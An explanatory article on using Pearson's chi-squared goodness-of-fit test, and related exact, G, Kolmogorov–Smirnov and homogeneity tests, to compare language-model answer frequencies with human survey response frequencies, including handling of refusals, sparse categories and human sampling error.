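# Chi-squared goodness-of-fit tests of model responses against human response frequencies

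## What the test compares and how it is calculated

The chi-squared goodness-of-fit test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900, checks whether a set of counts fits proportions chosen in advance. Researchers use it on large language models to see whether a model gives each possible answer to a question about as often as people do.

Suppose people answered a multiple-choice question, and 50% chose A, 30% chose B and 20% chose C. These proportions are the human baseline. A researcher then puts the same question to a model 100 times and records one answer each time, with each response counting as one run. The model chooses A in 62 runs, B in 25 and C in 13, so it chooses A more often than people did. Chance could account for some of that difference. Even a model that picked each answer with the human probabilities would produce a split of exactly 50, 30 and 20 in less than 1% of sets of 100 runs.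 The researcher has to decide whether 62, 25 and 13 is within the range that such a model would ordinarily produce.

### Why a model's answers vary, and why their distribution matters

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token, so 100 runs are close to 100 copies of one answer.

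The choice of temperature can determine whether a model's responses match people's. Suppose a model replies with a single letter, and its unadjusted probabilities are 62% for A, 25% for B and 13% for C. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 83%, 13% and 4%. At a temperature of 2 they become 48%, 30% and 22%, which is very close to the human baseline. If the model writes out its reasoning first, randomness accumulates over the whole text, and no simple formula links temperature to the final letter. Any finding about whether a model answers as people do therefore applies only to the model, prompt and temperature tested.

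Two sets of answers can differ even when their scores or averages agree, so comparing only these simpler measures can miss the difference. Suppose A is the correct answer and half the people chose it. A model that picks A in half its runs and B in the other half matches the human score of 50%, even if a fifth of the people chose C and the model never did. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Beyond Averages*, where they had models replay a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. The models reproduced fairly well how purchases shifted from one experimental condition to another. But no model, including those that matched the human averages well, came closer to the human distribution of quantities bought than a crude baseline that ignored the conditions and repeated the pooled human answers.

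A model's exam score also doesn't show whether its wrong answers resemble people's. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the models' probabilities for each option with the shares of human test-takers who chose it. Only a few very large models, on one subset of the items, did significantly better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. In opinion surveys, models' answers usually seem to agree too much. *SocioBench* (2025) looked at ten questions on which people's answers clustered on a few options, and found that models generally exaggerated the clustering, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct most of all. Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly than people did. Ten questions and four models, all from 2024 and 2025, are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that models can miss the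 human distribution in either direction.

Many of these studies report a distance between the two distributions. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to reporting only a distance, because there are many to choose from and no clear value at which one becomes large. The choice of distance affected the result in work on security surveys, where *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found large mismatches between most models and the human answers on a chi-squared measure, but the same models looked close to people on another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

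Hong and colleagues instead propose a hypothesis test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce. They tried it on GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, using 498 contentious survey questions and prompts that told the model to answer as a member of a demographic group. For every group, the test rejected equality on at least three-quarters of the questions. They used a homogeneity test, which allows for sampling error in the human answers as well as the model's, but the reasoning is the same for a goodness-of-fit test. Their first objection still partly applies, because someone has to choose the test statistic, and they used two. The test does address their second objection, but only if a "large" gap means one larger than chance would readily explain.

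### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the researcher tests. Here it is that, over an unlimited number of runs, the model would give each answer in exactly the human proportion:

H₀: P(A) = 0.50, P(B) = 0.30, P(C) = 0.20

The alternative hypothesis is that at least one of these probabilities is different. Both hypotheses concern only frequencies, so a model could satisfy H₀ while arriving at its answers in a way that has nothing in common with human thought.

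The calculation must explicitly include the human proportions, which are easy to leave out. The test function in the statistical software R checks whether all answers are equally likely unless the user supplies other probabilities, according to its manual page, the R Project's *Pearson's Chi-squared Test for Count Data*. For the counts 62, 25 and 13, that default yields a statistic of 39.1, which compares the counts with equal proportions instead of the human ones. Using the human proportions yields 6.16.

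With the same counts, the test can reject one null hypothesis but not another. In an example from LibreTexts' *The χ2 Goodness-of-fit Test*, 200 people each imagine drawing a card at random, and 35 pick clubs, 51 diamonds, 64 hearts and 50 spades. These counts differ significantly from an even split over the four suits, but not from a theory that people choose red cards 60% of the time, which the textbook made up for the example and calls silly.

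### The statistic

For each answer, the expected count E is the number of runs n multiplied by the human proportion, which gives 50, 30 and 20 here. The observed count O is the number of runs in which the model gave that answer. Pearson's statistic is the sum, over all the answers, of the squared gap divided by the expected count:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

| Answer | Human proportion | Expected, E | Observed, O | O − E | (O − E)² / E |
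|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 50 | 62 | +12 | 2.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 25 | −5 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.20 | 20 | 13 | −7 | 2.45 |
| Total | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6.16 |

X² is zero when every observed count equals its expected count, and it grows as the differences between them get larger. The differences are squared because they would otherwise cancel out. Both columns of counts add up to 100, so the surplus on A always equals the combined shortfalls on B and C.

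Dividing by E measures each squared gap against ordinary chance variation. Large counts fluctuate more than small ones, so a shortfall of 7 adds 2.45 to X² when E is 20, but only 0.10 when E is 500. The clearest explanation for dividing by E, rather than its square or square root, is an argument by the statistician Ronald Fisher, the last of the proofs collected in Benhamou and Melot (2018), *Seven proofs of the Pearson Chi-squared independence test and its graphical interpretation*. If the number of runs were not fixed, and As, Bs and Cs arrived independently of one another, each count would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such arrivals. A Poisson distribution's variance (the average squared gap from the mean) equals its mean, so the average squared gap would be E. Dividing by E would then make each answer contribute 1 to the sum on average, however common or rare the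 answer.

### Why the sum follows a chi-squared distribution

To judge whether 6.16 is large, the researcher needs to know the distribution of X² when the null hypothesis is true. With enough runs, each count is close to normally distributed, so X² behaves like a sum of squared normal variables. If such variables are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their squares has a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables.

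The gaps for A, B and C are not independent, however, because the researcher fixed the number of runs and each run yields only one answer. If the model gave A 62 times and B 25 times in 100 runs, it must have given C 13 times. With k possible answers, only k − 1 counts are free to vary. This number is the test's degrees of freedom (df), which is 2 in the example.

The test has k − 1 degrees of freedom rather than k because the counts must add up to n. With n fixed, the variance of a count is np(1 − p), where p is the human proportion. Dividing this by E = np gives 1 − p, the answer's average contribution to X². In the example, the three averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2. In general they add up to k − 1, because the proportions add up to 1. The proofs that Benhamou and Melot collected show that the whole distribution of X², not only its average, approaches the chi-squared distribution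 with k − 1 df as n grows. Geometrically, the gaps, each divided by √E, are the coordinates of a point in k dimensions. The fixed total confines the point to a flat space with one dimension fewer, chance scatters it equally in every direction within that space, and X² is its squared distance from the centre.

With two possible answers, the test has one degree of freedom and reduces to the ordinary z-test for a proportion, with X² equal to the square of the z-score. For example, if people split evenly between yes and no and a model answers yes in 60 runs out of 100, X² is 100/50 + 100/50 = 4 and the z-score is (60 − 50)/5 = 2.

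Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, had the correct rule for proportions known beforehand. But he mistakenly thought the rule needed no adjustment when the researcher estimates the expected counts from the data being tested. Fisher (1922), in *On the Interpretation of χ2 from Contingency Tables*, introduced the term "degrees of freedom" and corrected the rule for tables of counts. Stigler (2008), in *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired*, recounts that Fisher dealt with the general case in 1924, subtracting one degree of freedom for each quantity estimated from the data.

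Pearson's dice example shows the effect of this correction. His data came from 26,306 throws of twelve dice, sorted into 13 categories by how many dice showed a five or a six. He found X² = 43.87 when he tested the counts against fair dice, and a value that large would occur by chance about 16 times in a million. He then replaced the fair probability of 1/3 with 0.3377, the share of fives and sixes in those same throws. X² fell to 17.78, and Pearson put the probability of so large a value at 0.123, which corresponds to 12 df. Fisher's rule leaves 11 df, because one parameter was estimated from the data, and gives a probability of 0.087. A human baseline is not estimated from the model's counts, so a comparison with it keeps the full k − 1 df.

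### The result, and which answer is responsible

The p-value is the probability of getting an X² at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With 2 df, p = e^(−X²/2), so X² = 6.16 gives p = 0.046. This is just below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, which corresponds to X² = 5.99 at 2 df. A researcher would report the three counts, the human proportions and then "χ²(2) = 6.16, p = 0.046", with the df in brackets. A researcher would also name the test, because other tests use the same reference distribution. The closely related G-test, which uses logarithms of O/E, gives a statistic of 6.36 and p = 0.042 on these data.

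A significant X² leaves open which answer caused it. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, searched recent psychology articles and found 34 chi-squared tests with more than one degree of freedom. In almost all of them the authors stopped at the overall result. The simplest way to go further is to calculate a standardised residual for each answer, which is the gap divided by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis:

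(O − E) / √(np(1 − p))

The residual is 12/5 = 2.40 for A, −5/4.58 = −1.09 for B and −7/4 = −1.75 for C. An answer counts as out of line if its residual is beyond about ±2, or about ±3 when there are many answers. By this criterion, only the model's surplus of As is out of line. The shortfall on C is suggestive at most, and the shortfall on B is unremarkable.

Testing three answers also gives three chances of a false alarm. Sharpe mentions the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of comparisons. For three answers, this raises the limit from 1.96 to 2.39, which A's residual still just exceeds. He adds that researchers can arguably skip the correction if they use the residuals only to decide where to look.

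The signs of the residuals show the direction of each difference, which X² does not. A model that gave A 38 times, B 35 times and C 27 times would have the same X² of 6.16 and the same p-value as the model in the example, even though it gives C more often than humans do and the example model gives A more often.

Names for these residuals differ between programs. Some software, including SPSS, calls (O − E)/√E the "standardised residual" and the formula above the "adjusted residual". The R manual calls (O − E)/√E the Pearson residual. In the example, the Pearson residuals are 1.70, −0.91 and −1.57. Their squares add up to X², but their variance under the null hypothesis is 1 − p rather than 1, so anyone who applied the limit of 2 to them would miss the surplus of As.

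### What the p-value means

Simulation is the simplest way to understand p = 0.046. A computer draws 100 answers at random from the human proportions, calculates X², and repeats this many times. The R Project's chi-squared test function has an option to do this, with 2,000 repetitions by default. About 92 of the 2,000 simulated sets should have an X² of 6.16 or more.

The p-value cannot be the probability that the model is human-like, because every one of those sets came from a process that matches the human proportions perfectly. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 questions and it has exactly the human probabilities on all of them. Around 50 questions will still give p below 0.05, even though the model matches people just as well on those as on the other 950. To get from a p-value to the probability of a match, one would also need to know how common matches are to begin with and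 how often the test detects a mismatch, neither of which is in the data. A large p-value doesn't prove a match either. The counts fitted the invented theory about red cards well enough, even though there was no reason to believe it.

The p-value also doesn't measure how far the model's responses are from people's. If the researcher had used 200 runs and got 124, 50 and 26, the percentages would be the same as before, but X² would be 12.33 and p would be 0.002. This is Gurvich and Naumova's (2025) main objection to the test in *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test*. They take a table of 80 observations with X² = 0.8, multiply every entry by 1,000, and get X² = 800. They argue that a reasonable test should lead to the same decision for both tables because the proportions are the same, and they conclude that the chi-squared test cannot in general be used to check whether proportions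 agree.

The arithmetic behind the objection is right, but the conclusion goes too far. A table of 80,000 observations contains far more evidence than a table of 80, and a test of whether chance could explain a gap should reflect that. The objection is valid against anyone who treats X² or p as a measure of how large the gap is. Dividing X² by the number of runs removes the dependence on n, giving 0.062 for both the 100 runs and the 200.

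### Conditions for the result

The figure of 0.046 is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. The calculation treats the human proportions as exact, with no sampling error, although most baselines come from a limited number of people. It also assumes that the runs are independent draws with the same probabilities each time. Asking the question 100 times within one long conversation would violate this assumption, since the model could see its earlier answers. The independence assumption applies to the runs, but Gurvich and Naumova list it as zero covariance between the counts, which cannot be right because counts that share a fixed total are bound to be negatively correlated.

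Each run must also count towards exactly one answer. A response that names both A and C, or that declines to choose, can't be counted until the researcher decides how to classify it. That decision affects the observed total, which the expected total must match. If the model refuses in 6 of the 100 runs and the researcher leaves those runs out, the expected counts must be calculated from 94 runs. Otherwise the gaps will no longer sum to zero and the argument for k − 1 df fails. Published percentages that add up to 99 or 101 after rounding cause a smaller mismatch, and R stops with an error unless the user turns on rescaling. The observed values must also be counts, not percentages. A researcher who made 1,000 runs and entered the percentages 62, 25 and 13 would get X² = 6.16 when the correct value is 61.6.

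The chi-squared distribution is an approximation that is accurate only when the expected counts are large enough. The usual minimum is 5 for every answer, and some authors recommend 10, though Gurvich and Naumova point out that neither number seems to have a mathematical justification. The smallest expected count in the example is 20, above both minimums.

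## Choosing the answer categories and handling rare answers

The chi-squared test treats all the responses in a category as the same, so the choice of categories decides which differences it can detect. In the running example, 50% of people answered A, 30% B and 20% C, and the model gave those answers 62, 25 and 13 times in 100 runs. Merging two of the three answers produces a different test of the same runs:

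| Categories compared | X² | df | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6.16 | 2 | 0.046 |
| A against B or C | 5.76 | 1 | 0.016 |
| C against A or B | 3.06 | 1 | 0.080 |
| B against A or C | 1.19 | 1 | 0.28 |

All four calculations are correct, but they test different hypotheses. If A is the right answer, merging B and C tests whether the model is right as often as people are, regardless of which wrong answers it gives. Merging A and C tests only whether the model answers B as often as people do, and B is the answer on which the model came closest to people. Each two-category X² is the square of the standardised residual for the unmerged answer.

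Researchers have to choose the grouping before they see the counts, because the result depends on it. Someone who tried all four groupings and reported the smallest p-value would reject about 12% of models that match people exactly, instead of 5%. To show a match, they could instead compare B with the rest and report p = 0.28. *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests* (McDonald, 2014) also advises deciding on any merging before the analysis. *An introduction to how chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (Perkins, Tygert and Ward, 2012) calls regrouping "a black art" that can distort the result. A defensible grouping follows from the research question, as when a study of whether people support a policy merges "agree" with "strongly agree".

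### How large the expected counts must be

Researchers usually merge categories because some expected counts are too small for the chi-squared approximation. The common minimum of 5 simplifies a rule by William Cochran. In *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit*, Cochran (1952) considered the approximation good enough if a p-value of 0.05 from the chi-squared table corresponds to a true value between 0.04 and 0.06. In 1954 he added that an expected count as low as 1 is acceptable if only about one category in five has an expected count below 5. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, note that he never explained the basis for the rule.

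The minimum expected count determines how many times the model must be run. If 2% of people gave the rarest answer, an expected count of 5 requires 250 runs and an expected count of 1 requires 50. Extra runs are usually easy to collect, so running the model more times is better than merging categories.

Later work largely supports Cochran's rule, with exceptions. Kroonenberg and Verbeek calculated exact p-values for 1.3 million contingency tables that satisfied it. The larger tables stayed within his limits, but in two-by-three tables a nominal p-value of 0.05 corresponded to exact values from about 0.03 to 0.07. Contingency tables cross-classify two variables, so these results are only indirect evidence about tests that compare one set of counts with fixed proportions.

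Koehler and Larntz (1978), in *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, simulated the one-sample comparison with 3 to 1,000 categories. When all the categories were equally likely, the chi-squared approximation held even with expected counts of 0.25, as long as n was at least 10 and n²/k was at least 10, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of categories. When the proportions were unequal and many expected counts were below 1, the test rejected true null hypotheses too often. People's answers rarely split evenly, so the result for unequal proportions matters more here.

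With only two answers, a minimum expected count of 5 is too low. McDonald gives the example of 11 torn knee ligaments, nine in the right knee and two in the left, tested against an even split. Both expected counts are 5.5, yet the chi-squared test gives p = 0.035 when the exact probability is 0.065. For two-by-two tables, Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend a minimum of 15, and add that an exact test is so quick that one might as well use it.

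### Why small expected counts mislead

The chi-squared distribution is smooth, but a count with a very small expectation is nearly always 0 or 1, and X² jumps when the count goes from 0 to 1. Suppose one person in a thousand gave a fourth answer, D, and C's share was 19.9%. In 100 runs, the expected count for D is 0.1. If the model never answers D, this category adds 0.1 to X². If the model answers D once, it adds (1 − 0.1)²/0.1 = 8.1, which alone exceeds 7.81, the 5% threshold at 3 df.

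A model with exactly the human probabilities would give D at least once in about 9.5% of sets of 100 runs, and the test would reject the model whenever this happened. Chance variation in A, B and C brings the total false-alarm rate to about 11%, more than double the intended 5%.

### Exact and simulated p-values

An exact multinomial test avoids the chi-squared approximation. The researcher lists every possible set of counts, calculates the probability of each under the human proportions, and adds up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the observed set. With three answers and five runs, there are 21 possible sets. If the model gives A once, B once and C three times, X² is 5.07, and nine of the 21 sets have an X² at least that large. Their probabilities add up to a p-value of 0.089, while the chi-squared distribution gives 0.079.

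The word "exact" describes how the researcher calculates the probabilities, but doesn't specify which sets count as extreme. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (Resin, 2020) notes that some authors use the name for a version that ranks the sets by probability instead of by X². In the five-run example, that version gives 0.10 because it also counts the set with no As, three Bs and two Cs. A report should therefore name the statistic as well as the method.

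Listing every possible set of counts becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. For 100 runs, there are 5,151 sets with three answers, 4.6 million with five, and about 4 trillion with ten. Resin's algorithm examines only the sets near the expected counts, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of answers.

Simulating sets of runs from the human proportions, as R's test function can do, has no such limit. Perkins and colleagues give the standard error of the resulting Monte Carlo p-value as √(p(1 − p)/ℓ), where ℓ is the number of simulated sets. With 2,000 sets and p = 0.046, the standard error is 0.005, so two researchers with the same data could easily get p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. With 100,000 sets, it falls to 0.0007. The permutation test of Hong, Caldas and Liu is a related method that reshuffles the human and model answers.

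In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used a simulation-based test, a Monte Carlo version of Fisher's exact test, to look for stereotyped associations in about 650,000 stories by 23 language models. They considered it more robust than the chi-squared approximation at their sample sizes. McDonald recommends exact tests for any sample below 1,000, but admits that this is just a round number. Since a simulation takes seconds, there is little reason to rely on a cut-off at all.

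However, X² can be insensitive even when its p-value is accurate. Suppose the model gives A 62 times, B 25 times, C 13 times and D never. Without D in the baseline, p was 0.046. Including D, which almost nobody gives, raises the simulated p-value to about 0.14 and hides the surplus of As, because so many of the simulated sets contain a single D and therefore have a large X².

Perkins and colleagues blame the division by near-zero proportions. They prefer the root-mean-square difference between the observed and expected proportions, which avoids this division, with a simulated p-value. But this statistic gives rare answers very little weight. If a model gave D in 3% of runs, thirty times the human rate, the statistic would barely change. It suits a researcher who cares about the common answers, but X² is more suitable when a surplus of rare answers would be important.

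### The G-test

The formula for the G-test is:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

G and X² usually agree when the expected counts are large, but a rare answer affects G less than X². According to Koehler and Larntz, one occurrence of an answer with an expected count of 0.01 adds 98 to X² but only about 7 to G.

But the chi-squared approximation is often worse for G than for X². In the same simulations, with 100 equally likely categories and an expected count of 5 in each, the G-test rejected a true null hypothesis 12.6% of the time at the 5% level. With expected counts of 0.5, it rejected only 0.24% of the time.

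García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2025), in *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Categorical Models of Psychological Processes*, explain the second kind of error. A category with an expected count near zero almost always stays empty, so it contributes no variation, but the usual formula counts a degree of freedom for it. In their simulations of people judging which of two stimuli lasted longer, the false alarm rate fell as low as 0.07%. Subtracting one degree of freedom for every expected count below 0.06 brought the rate back to about 5%. They tested this correction only on tasks with two or three responses, so simulating the distribution of G is safer for other tasks.

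The choice between the two statistics also depends on the kind of mismatch the researcher expects. Resin reports that, when the null hypothesis is an even split, X² is better at detecting responses concentrated on a few categories, and G is better when the responses still cover many. Models often concentrate their answers more than people do, so X² is often the better choice when the human proportions are even. When they are uneven, neither statistic is always better.

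### Refusals and other answers that nobody gave

A model may decline to answer, name two options or produce text that fits no option. If no one in the human data did so, the expected count is zero, and both (O − E)²/E and ln(O/E) require dividing by zero. The zero often comes from how the survey team prepared the data, so it may not mean that people never respond this way. If it did, a single refusal by the model would disprove the null hypothesis without any test.

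People sometimes decline survey questions, and researchers commonly remove those cases before calculating percentages. In the European survey data behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), 14.9% of respondents didn't place themselves on the left–right scale. If a model declined that question in 15 of 100 runs, it would match the human rate almost exactly. But if the human percentages left out the people who declined, the expected count of refusals would be zero. When the human refusal rate is available, the researcher should add it back to the baseline and treat refusal as an ordinary category.

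Unusable responses also have different causes. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), between 0.2% and 0.8% of the human ratings were invalid. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gave invalid responses much more often than models trained to follow instructions, often because they ignored the answer format or listed several options. The few invalid responses from instruction-trained models included refusals, such as a statement that the model couldn't make a hiring decision. A clearer prompt may fix a formatting failure, but a refusal is part of the model's response to the question.

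The most common solution is to exclude unusable runs and calculate the expected counts from the rest. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) specified this in advance for both people and models, and required at least 10% of each group's responses to be valid. After exclusion, the test compares only the answers the model does give with people's answers. If people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that refuses in 40 of 100 runs and gives those answers 30, 18 and 12 times has X² = 0, a perfect match despite the refusals. Rerunning the model until it answers has the same effect and is easier to overlook.

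Excluding refusals can also create a mismatch among the remaining answers. Suppose a model would have matched people, but refuses every time it would have said C. It gives A 50 times and B 30 times, and the expected counts for A, B and C in the 80 usable runs are 40, 24 and 16. X² is then 20, and the model appears to favour A and B because its refusals replaced every C answer.

A refusal still counts as a refusal when it contains a number. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to rate behaviour in particular societies. Only GPT-5 refused, in 195 calls (0.24% of its total). Some refusals contained a general estimate within the rating scale. The study left these estimates out because the model had declined the question about that society and answered a different one. It separately counted another 84 calls that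 returned no content. Most were failed requests, which don't show what the model would have answered.

As an alternative to excluding refusals, the researcher can count them in a separate category, test the usable answers, and state the refusal rate beside the result. For example, six refusals in 100 runs give a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. This works even when the human refusal rate is unknown, and it prevents a good fit from hiding a high refusal rate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reported invalid outputs this way in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for probabilities on World Values Survey questions, 85% of its outputs were invalid, and they called the remaining results effectively unusable.

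Replacing the zero with a small invented number is a poor solution because the choice of number would decide the result. With one refusal in 100 runs, an expected count of 0.5 adds 0.5 to X², one of 0.1 adds 8.1, and one of 0.01 adds 98. Agresti and Yang (1987), writing about tables with many sparse cells, warned that adding constants to empty cells "can cause havoc" with the distribution of Pearson's statistic.

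Merging a model's refusals with another answer makes sense only if the two mean the same thing. If the survey offered "Prefer not to say", refusals can reasonably be merged with it. Merging them with the midpoint of an opinion scale isn't reasonable, because it would count every refusal as a moderate opinion.

An answer that people gave but the model never gives causes no such difficulty. The observed count is zero and the expected count is positive, so the category adds E to X². Even a model that always gives one answer has a well-defined X², equal to n(1 − p)/p, where p is the human proportion for that answer. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, every simulated respondent said "Never" when asked how often they cycled. The study had to leave that question out of one analysis because it divided by the spread of the answers, which was zero, but a chi-squared test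 could have included it.

### Answers that have an order

X² depends only on the gap in each category, so rearranging the categories leaves it unchanged. That is appropriate for unordered options but wasteful for a rating scale. Suppose that 20% of people chose each point on a five-point scale, and that four models each answered 100 times:

| Model | Counts at points 1 to 5 | X² | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
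|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| R | 30, 10, 30, 10, 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| S | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Models P and Q both have X² = 10, with 4 df and p = 0.04. But compared with the counts expected from the human frequencies, P has ten responses at point 1 that should be at the neighbouring point 2, while Q has ten at one end of the scale that should be at the other.

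The last two columns use cumulative proportions, which are the shares of responses at or below each point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the model's cumulative proportions and the human ones. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, it equals the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs. This distance is 0.1 for P, whose gaps are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and 0.4 for Q, whose four gaps are all 0.1.

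The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is useful for finding a consistent shift along the scale. It separates S, which has moved towards the low end, from R, whose surpluses and shortfalls alternate, although X² is 20 for both. It can't separate P from Q, because their largest gaps are equal. Its p-values must also be calculated for categories, because the usual formula for continuous measurements gives about 0.27 for P and Q, when the true p-value is between 0.05 and 0.14. *Goodness-of-fit tests for discrete data* (1977) recommends a discrete version of the test for ordered categories, since it uses their order and is exact even in small samples.

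The Wasserstein distance is the better choice when it matters how far responses have moved. It also detects a split towards both ends of the scale, which leaves the mean unchanged. For example, counts of 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40 give a distance of 0.6.

Even a model with exactly the human probabilities would have an average distance of about 0.14 on this scale in 100 runs, so the distance has to be compared with what chance would produce. P's distance of 0.1 is below that average. A simulated test based on the Wasserstein distance would give a p-value above 0.5 for P and about 0.005 for Q, whereas the chi-squared test gave 0.04 for both. P's responses do fall on points 1 and 2 at different rates from people's, but the difference, measured in scale steps, is too small to distinguish from chance.

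The main objection to the Wasserstein distance is that it assumes a spacing between answers. Counting each step as one unit treats "strongly disagree" as being as far from "disagree" as "disagree" is from "neutral", and the responses don't establish that. The choice of spacing can reverse a ranking. With equal steps, a model with counts of 40, 0, 20, 20 and 20 has a distance of 0.2, and one with 20, 30, 20, 20 and 10 has a distance of 0.3. If the step from point 1 to point 2 counts double, the distances become 0.4 and 0.3. No choice of spacing can put Q closer to people than P, because Q's cumulative gap is at least as large as P's at every step. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the answers.

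Chen and colleagues dealt with the same objection by adding a measure that needs no numerical codes, the earth mover's distance. By this measure, models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by more scale steps than a simple prediction from demographic data. They also found that models exaggerate how far demographics determine opinions. They first tested this with a measure that treated the answers as numbers, then with Cramér's V, a chi-squared-based measure of association that treats the answers as unordered, and the exaggeration appeared in both analyses.

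## Whether the human frequencies are known or estimated

The goodness-of-fit test allows for chance variation in the model's answers but treats the human proportions as fixed. In the running example, those proportions were 50%, 30% and 20%. If they came from a study of 100 people, another 100 people from the same population could easily have split 46%, 35% and 19%. Because the test ignores this variation, it rejects too many models that match people.

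### When exact proportions are a fair assumption

Penn State's *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* gives an example with known proportions. It supposes that 60% of a university's students are women and that a sample of 100 students contains 53 women, which gives X² = 2.04 and p = 0.15. A university can count all its students, so the 60% has no sampling error.

Researchers rarely know the human frequencies exactly, but a very large survey can estimate them closely. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared the answers of 43 models with those of about 3.2 million people who took the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey in 2019. Chen and colleagues ran their models on only about 100 respondents per question, but calculated the human proportions from the full survey datasets.

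The proportions are also exact if the researcher stipulates them. A company might require a simulated customer to turn down an offer 30% of the time, and the test would check the model against that target. A researcher could also define the baseline as the answers of one group, such as one hospital's medical residents. The test would be valid for those residents, but its result wouldn't extend to residents elsewhere, and readers usually want to know about the wider population.

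Many human baselines come from experiments with 50 to 500 participants, so their response frequencies are estimates of those in a much larger population. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the availability of foods or habitats from a sample, then test whether animals use them in proportion to that availability. According to *On the use of chi-square analyses in studies of resource utilization*, the goodness-of-fit test needs accurate maps of the resources or estimates from very large samples. When the samples are small, the test's false-positive rate can exceed the nominal level.

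### How much error a small human sample adds

The size of this excess depends on the number of runs, n, and the number of people, m. Suppose the model and the human population give an answer with the same probability, p. The model's observed proportion has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the proportion among the people sampled has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The runs and the people are independent, so the variance of the gap between the two proportions is the sum:

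p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/m = [p(1 − p)/n] × (1 + n/m)

The goodness-of-fit test allows only for the part in square brackets. The covariances between answers grow by the same factor, 1 + n/m, so under the null hypothesis X² behaves approximately like a chi-squared variable with the usual k − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by that factor. Its average is (k − 1)(1 + n/m) instead of k − 1.

With 2 df, the p-value is e^(−X²/2), as before, so stretching the distribution by 1 + n/m turns the true false-positive rate at the 5% level into

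0.05^(1/(1 + n/m))

| People in the baseline | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 87% | 99% |
| 100 | 22% | 76% | 97% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 37% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 22% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% | 6.6% | 22% |

Every figure in the table should be 5%. If a second sample of 100 people from the same population replaced the 100 model runs, the test would still find a significant difference 22% of the time. The rate rises with the number of answer options. With five options, it is 31% for 100 runs and 93% for 1,000 runs, each against 100 people.

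Under Cochran's tolerance, a test at a nominal 5% level can have a true false-positive rate of up to 6%. As a rough guide, staying within this limit on a question with three possible answers takes a human baseline of about 15 people per model run. A baseline of 3.2 million people is easily large enough for 10,000 runs, but one of 1,000 people is too small for 100.

If the human figures in the running example came from 100 people, the factor is 2. Dividing 6.16 by 2 gives 3.08, and p rises from 0.046 to 0.21. The evidence that the model differs from people has largely disappeared, although none of the percentages have changed. For p to stay below 0.05, the human sample would need roughly 3,500 people.

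Extra model runs reduce only the model's share of the error. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found that repeated sets of responses from the same model and prompt had almost identical distributions, and concluded that randomness in the model's output couldn't explain the gap from the human survey. The human proportions still have a variance of p(1 − p)/m, however stable the model is.

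### The homogeneity test

The homogeneity test allows for sampling error on both sides. Its null hypothesis is that the runs and the people's answers come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. The researcher first pools the two sets of counts to estimate the shared proportions. If people gave an answer H times and the model gave it M times, the pooled proportion is

c = (H + M) / (m + n)

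The expected counts are then mc for people and nc for the model. The statistic adds up (O − E)²/E over every answer in both groups, so three possible answers give six terms. It still has k − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the two groups are the same size, the statistic simplifies to Σ (H − M)²/(H + M). *Statistical Description of Data* (2007), a chapter of the textbook *Numerical Recipes*, explains why the denominator is the sum of the two counts and not their average. Each term should be the squared difference between the counts divided by the variance of that difference, and the variance of a difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances.

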